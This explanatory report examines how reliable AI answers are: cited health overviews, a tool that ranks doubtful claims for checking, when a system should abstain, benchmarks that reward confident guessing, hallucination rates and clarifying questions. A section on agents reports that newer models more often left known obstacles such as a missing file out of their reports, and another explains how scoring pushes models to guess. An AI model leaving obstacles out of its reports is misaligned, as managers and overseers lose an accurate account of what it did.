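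Of the trending claims, 7.0 percent did not appear in the text of the cited pages, 2.7 percent contradicted it, and 1.4 percent concerned points on which the pages gave conflicting information. The researchers did not check YouTube or other social media sites, which may have supported some of the claims missing from the text.

Readers who open the sources can discover that a claim is missing from them. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but that instruction wasn't on any of the cited pages.

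However, readers often have no link to open. A further 20.8 percent of all statements in the health overviews were factual claims without a citation. Overviews with no sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6 percent) than for low-risk ones (6.4 percent), although this pattern was weaker for short questions.

Readers also can't use citations to judge which overviews are good. Overviews without sources scored 40.4 percent on doctors' criteria for accuracy and completeness, and those with sources scored 39.2 percent, which is not a significant difference. Scores didn't rise with the share of statements that the cited pages supported, either. But these scores mostly reflect what an overview left out. Missing content accounted for 89 percent of the points lost for accuracy, and stated errors for only 11 percent. A claim may therefore still be more likely to be true if its source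 supports it.

### Where to spend five checks

Readers can't check every statement in a long answer. U-Lens, the prototype from Mei and colleagues, helps them choose what to check by breaking the answer's uncertainty down into five kinds of item: words or phrases, sentences, passages, relations within a sentence, and relations between sentences.

A small statistical model estimates the chance that each word, sentence or passage is factually supported, mainly from token probabilities and length. The researchers trained it on parts of 120 answers that another AI had fact-checked with web searches. A language model checks relations, such as whether two dates fit together. The list shows the most doubtful items first, and clicking on one opens a card with an explanation, a suggested next step and an estimate of the effort. The suggested step might be a web search for an exact date or a follow-up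 question for a vague sentence.

The researchers tested U-Lens with 18 people aged 18 to 26. Each person reviewed two long answers from the model Qwen3-8B, as if preparing notes for a teammate. They had U-Lens for one answer and a simpler display for the other, which used the same statistical model to label each sentence as having low, medium or high support.

Participants had to use exactly five checks on each answer. For each check, they could open a Wikipedia page, ask another AI model, or go back to the model that wrote the answer. They could also postpone judgement or rely on what they already knew.

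| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct verdicts on checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% (not significant) |
| Time per check | 3.5 min | 2.7 min |
| Total time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Quality of final notes (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

People with U-Lens were much better at choosing what to check, but their verdicts were not significantly more accurate. About 97 percent of the items they checked were wrong, so calling every item wrong would have been more accurate than their verdicts, which were right 72.5 percent of the time. They often looked at a real error and failed to recognise or confirm it.

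The choice of items was better than the statistical model's accuracy would predict. In a test on other answers, where about 19 percent of the items contained errors, the model had an AUROC of 0.726. If its scores followed normal distributions, only about half of the top-ranked tenth would be real errors. Participants' own judgement, the separate search for contradictions or the choice of study answers may have helped. The sample is also small and may include fewer than 18 people, because 18 people averaging 1.75 checks each would have made 31.5 checks in total. Sixteen people would have made 28.

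U-Lens beat the plain labels, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of telling people why support was thin, because U-Lens also ranked the items and pointed to particular words, while the labels covered whole sentences. Sentences were the hardest units for the statistical model to score, with an AUROC of 0.650.

Participants' comments suggest that much of the benefit came from the ranking, since 16 of the 18 used the list, scores or highlights to decide where to look first. The explanations seem to have helped too. Seventeen said the cards helped them identify what was at issue, and nine said the cards changed or increased their suspicion. But eight complained of too much or repetitive information.

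The advice on what to do had less influence on which actions people took. They followed the main recommendation in 43 of 90 checks and used about as many different kinds of action as they did with the labels. But ten people said the advice helped them work out what to ask a model or look for on a page. A fairer test of explanations and advice would give everyone the same ranked list and show the cards to only half of the participants.

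A tool that directs attention this well can also draw it away from the text it doesn't mark. One participant said there was "no way" they would check a sentence that U-Lens had not marked, and six worried that it fragmented their reading. The results show how well people used five checks, but not how many errors remained in the answer they passed on.

### Requiring a check

U-Lens participants had to use their five checks to finish, whereas most products leave checking to the reader. A designer could require people to open a source before accepting an answer, or to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which measures that encouraged deliberation reduced overreliance, although people liked those measures less. They also cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking it was more worthwhile, and an experiment in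 which questions prompting people to reason about an AI answer helped them recognise flawed claims.

A prompt to think is easier to add than a compulsory check, and asking readers what a chart lacked made many more of them mention an absence. But giving readers more information does not always lead them to check more. Showing people a score for each step of a medical answer led them to search the web less.

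The experiment with Theta gives only a rough idea of how much time a compulsory check would take. People spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 when they had sources but did not open them. Their own answers were correct 60.1 percent of the time when they opened a source and 49.2 percent when they did not. If opening a source caused the whole difference, each additional correct answer took about nine minutes of checking. People forced to open a source might gain less, because they could click without reading.

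Requiring checks only on doubtful claims would save time, but how much depends on the detector. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the looser cut-off flagged 225, including 35 errors. At 2.65 minutes per claim, the average with U-Lens, checking them would take about ten hours, or 17 minutes per error. The stricter cut-off flagged 31 claims, including 12 errors. Checking those would take less than an hour and a half, or about seven minutes per error, but would miss most of the errors.

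## When is it better to leave a question unanswered?

Checking a doubtful claim can take a reader several minutes, and many readers don't recognise an error even when they are looking at it. A system can spare them this work by abstaining, which means declining to answer all or part of a question instead of guessing. However, abstaining also withholds guesses that would have been right.

### How sure a system needs to be

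Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and no answer is worth 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *c* = 3 points, the system should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%. At exactly 75%, it would average three right answers in every four, earning 3 points and losing 3.

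The right threshold depends on what the reader wants the answer for. The costs below are invented, for a user who asks when the town's bridge opened:

| Use of the year | Cost of a wrong year (*c*) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| Pub quiz without penalties | 0 | 0% |
| Caption in a family album | 1 | 50% |
| Newspaper article | 3 | 75% |
| Engraved plaque | 9 | 90% |

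In the earlier example, the system gave 1931 in six of ten attempts. If 1931 really had a 60 percent chance of being right, the system should give the year for the album but not for the newspaper. But such estimates can be badly wrong. If a model gives the same misprinted date in every attempt, no threshold would stop it from answering.

The rule also assumes that a reader who gets no answer is neither better nor worse off, but that reader may look elsewhere. If the answer they find is right with probability *q*, abstaining is worth *q* − *c*(1 − *q*), and the system should answer only when *p* is greater than *q*. The penalty *c* drops out because a wrong year on a plaque does the same harm wherever it came from. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without AI, nearly all of whom searched the web, answered 74.2 percent of questions correctly. Leaving aside the time they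 spent, an AI would have needed more than a 74.2 percent chance of being right to do better. But if a reader who gets no answer turns to a chatbot that is right 40 percent of the time, a system with a 60 percent chance of being right does harm by abstaining.

A system can also show its guess and mark it as doubtful. This is better than a blank if readers reject enough of the wrong guesses. Let *a* be the share of right guesses that readers accept and *b* the share of wrong ones. If rejecting a guess costs them nothing, showing it is worthwhile when

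*p* > *cb* / (*a* + *cb*)

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 89.2 percent of correct answers and 48.0 percent of wrong ones when the answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". With *c* = 3, those rates give a threshold of 62 percent, compared with 69 percent for the group that saw no hedges. A hedge would therefore justify showing some guesses that the system should otherwise withhold. If readers accepted right and wrong guesses equally often, the threshold would return to 75 percent, with or without a hedge.

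### Tests that reward guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". That makes *c* zero, so a model does best if it always guesses. If it is asked for a stranger's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models still state falsehoods confidently after the later stages of training, which are partly meant to reduce such errors.

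"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two models that know the same facts, one of which admits when it is unsure while the other always guesses. Suppose each knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions, and the guesser gets 30 of the other 300 right. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty, the guesser scores 730 and the other model 700, even though the guesser has made 270 false statements and the other model none.

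Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. The researchers doubt that more tests for invented facts would help much, because a model trained to admit uncertainty would still lose points on the existing benchmarks.

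"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing the main benchmarks instead. Each question would state a threshold *t*, such as 75 percent, and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is the earlier rule rearranged. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75 percent threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to 67 percent.) Some school and university entrance exams have long used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

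Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on the penalty. If a test doesn't state the penalty, a cautious model may do better under some marking schemes and a bold one under others. If the test states it, a single model can do best under all of them by adjusting how often it answers. Testers can also ask the same questions with different thresholds. When the threshold is 90 percent, fewer than a tenth of the answers a model gives should be wrong. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration", which doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number.

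Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, also argued that marking schemes without penalties encourage models to attempt every question. It wants penalties for invented facts, but thinks that in other work, such as coding a new software feature, an attempt is useful even if it might fail. Kalai and colleagues would add thresholds to coding benchmarks too, including SWE-bench, which runs tests on a model's changes to software. Considering *c*, the harm an error would do, could settle the disagreement. *c* is small if a programmer's own tests will catch a faulty change, so the model should try, but it is large if the change goes straight into a hospital's software.

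Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious and that a single mark suits a short answer better than a biography with ten claims. They also argue that web search alone does not solve the problem, because a benchmark without penalties still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

The argument that benchmarks encourage models to guess is mainly theoretical, and it doesn't establish how much less models would guess if the benchmarks changed. Developers also have a commercial reason to favour confident answers, since hedged answers can put customers off.

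### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis built its own test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The current version, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy.

The test's main result is a net score from −100 to 100. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a right one adds, so *c* is 1 and a model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure.

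A separate figure, the "hallucination rate", is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rates for GPT-6.2 in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis published the other rates in October 2026.

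| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The rate also depends on how much reasoning the user allows. The 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon is for its high setting, while Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports 4 percent for its medium setting.

The hallucination rate counts only the questions a model did not get right, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of its answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, the only model that answered more questions correctly, got 79 percent right and had a net score of 67, which implies that it was wrong on about 12 percent of questions. Its hallucination rate would then be 12/21, or roughly 57 percent, but only about 13 percent of the answers it gave would be wrong. The model with the best net score on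 the test thus guessed, rather than declining to answer, on more than half of the questions it did not get right.

A low rate can also go with few correct answers, as these three invented models show. Each faces 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Declined | 8 | 48 | 89 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 4% | 1% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 13% | 4% | 9% |
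| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | 68 | 48 | 9 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 | 44 | 44 | 7 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 9 | −28 | 32 | 1 |

Model C has the lowest hallucination rate because it declines to answer almost every question, but the answers it does give are more likely to be wrong than B's. Model A is the best choice when errors do little harm and the worst when they do serious harm. Some real models may resemble C. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current test, at 8 percent, but it is a very small model and is unlikely to have stored much of what the test covers. On an earlier version, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1 percent, according to Artificial Analysis.

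Caution also helped one model in that earlier version. GPT-6 Astra came first with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, although it answered fewer questions correctly. It must have given fewer wrong answers.

Some answers counted as "guessed" may be mistakes the model is sure of, such as a date it learned from a misprint, because the test can't tell the two apart. The test also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. A developer could reduce guesses by making the model more cautious, but would have to correct learned mistakes another way.

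### Obstacles left out of a report

Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks and report on what they did. These reports can also have gaps. Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files, but the March file is missing. If the agent adds up the other eleven and reports the total without comment, the manager will assume it covers the whole year.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the company's newest models were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, not to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. On most other tests of whether the models behave as intended, they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary, which specifies that these were "known obstacles". The models had already come across these obstacles, so a confidence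 threshold would not have helped.

Instructions made the omissions substantially rarer when OpenAI added them to Codex, its coding agent. This suggests that the models can report obstacles when told to, but developers who use them in other products may have to write such instructions themselves. For example, they could require the model to list every expected file and mark it "found" or "missing".

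The tendency to leave things out may extend beyond obstacles. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than GPT-6.1 Sol to omit key facts from its answers on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, a coding test, and scored 14 points lower.

### What people do without an answer

People without an AI answer often look for one themselves when other sources are available, as nearly everyone without AI did in the medical experiment. In the field experiment that Xu and colleagues describe, Google users also opened more of the ordinary search results when they saw no AI summary. But they still had a page of links, while a chatbot user may see only a refusal. Nobody in either experiment had asked an AI a question and been refused an answer, and people might react differently to that.

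Some users may switch to a system that guesses, though the evidence for this is indirect. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the medical search engine, and people rated graphs with visible gaps lower in quality than graphs with joined estimates. Both results concern opinions, and people who complain about a cautious system may keep using it. Even so, switching could cancel much of the benefit of abstention. If half the users who get no answer consult a source that is right 90 percent of the time and the other half ask a chatbot that is right 40 percent of the time, they will get the right answer 65 percent of the time. The system should then abstain only when its own chance of being right is below 65 percent.

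Rephrasing an unanswered question may bring out the right answer, since models may recall a fact under one wording and not another. It may also push the model into a guess that it had rightly withheld. A user can't easily tell which has happened unless the new answer comes with a source.

It is also uncertain whether abstention makes people trust later answers more. They would have good reason to if the system abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong. In the table above, 96 percent of Model B's answers are correct, compared with 87 percent of Model A's. But declining some questions could make a chatbot's remaining mistakes look verified, as happened with false headlines that carried no warnings in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments. The medical experiment suggests the opposite, since first-person hedges on some answers made people warier of the rest. A test of actual refusals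 would have to follow people through many questions and record where they go after a refusal and which later answers they accept.

### Refusing, answering in part or asking

A system that lacks part of what it needs can refuse outright, give the part it has and name the gap, or ask the user for more. The best choice depends on who has the missing information:

| Question | Full refusal | Partial answer that names the gap | Clarifying question |
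|---|---|---|---|
| When did the town's bridge open? | "I don't have a reliable year." | "The town's website gives 1931, but I found no record from the time." | None would help, because the user doesn't know either |
| How much of this drug should I give my dog? (The vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram.) | "I can't work out the dose." | "Give 5 milligrams for each kilogram your dog weighs." | "How much does your dog weigh?" |
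| How many beehives may I keep in my garden? | "I can't tell you the limit." | "The limit depends on local rules, which your council can give you." | "Which town is the garden in?" |

A full refusal is quick to read and can't mislead, but it gives the user nothing to work with. Partial answers usually serve better, because they tell the user what to look for or whom to ask. Zheng and colleagues cite research from 2019 on chatbots that fail to understand a request. When the chatbot explained the failure and offered options, people felt that the conversation took less effort and trusted more that it was processing what they wrote. The risk of a partial answer is that readers will overlook the gap. Someone in a hurry may copy "1931" from the partial answer about the bridge and ignore the rest of the sentence.

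Tests can also discourage partial answers. In AA-Omniscience, a partial answer lowers the hallucination rate as much as a refusal does, so that measure gives developers no reason to train a model to give the more useful partial answer.

Clarifying questions are the best option when the user has the missing fact, but they take effort to answer. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which good questions improved people's searches and poor ones hindered them. Their own experiment, in which people who had answered questions reviewed the assistant's answers less closely, indicates the size of a less obvious cost:

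| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Difference | 22 points | 24 points |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Answers on which people requested a change or more information | 54% | 40% |

The questions raised acceptance of correct and faulty answers by similar amounts, so people became barely better at telling them apart. The gap between the two acceptance rates measures this ability only roughly, because people could also reject a correct answer that did not suit their taste. The questions did make the answers suit people better, and requests based on personal preference fell from 19 to 11 percent.

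After the questions, people accepted 60 percent of answers with an error in a part the assistant had asked about and 43 percent of answers with an error elsewhere. They pointed out the error in 23 percent of the first group and 37 percent of the second.

These questions concerned preferences, and people might react differently to a question about a missing fact, such as the name of a town. But a similar oversight seems plausible. After the user names the town, a chatbot still has to find the town's beekeeping rules, and the user may assume that it has. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems show which requirements they have checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions, and that software run extra checks on the parts of an answer that the system asked about.

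Some users do not reply when a model asks them a question. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra then continues on reasonable assumptions where appropriate, but waits for the user before important decisions. This fits the threshold rule, since a wrong assumption does more harm when the decision is important. Continuing also replaces the missing information with a guess, which the user can correct only if the answer states it, as in "I assumed that your garden is in the town where you live."
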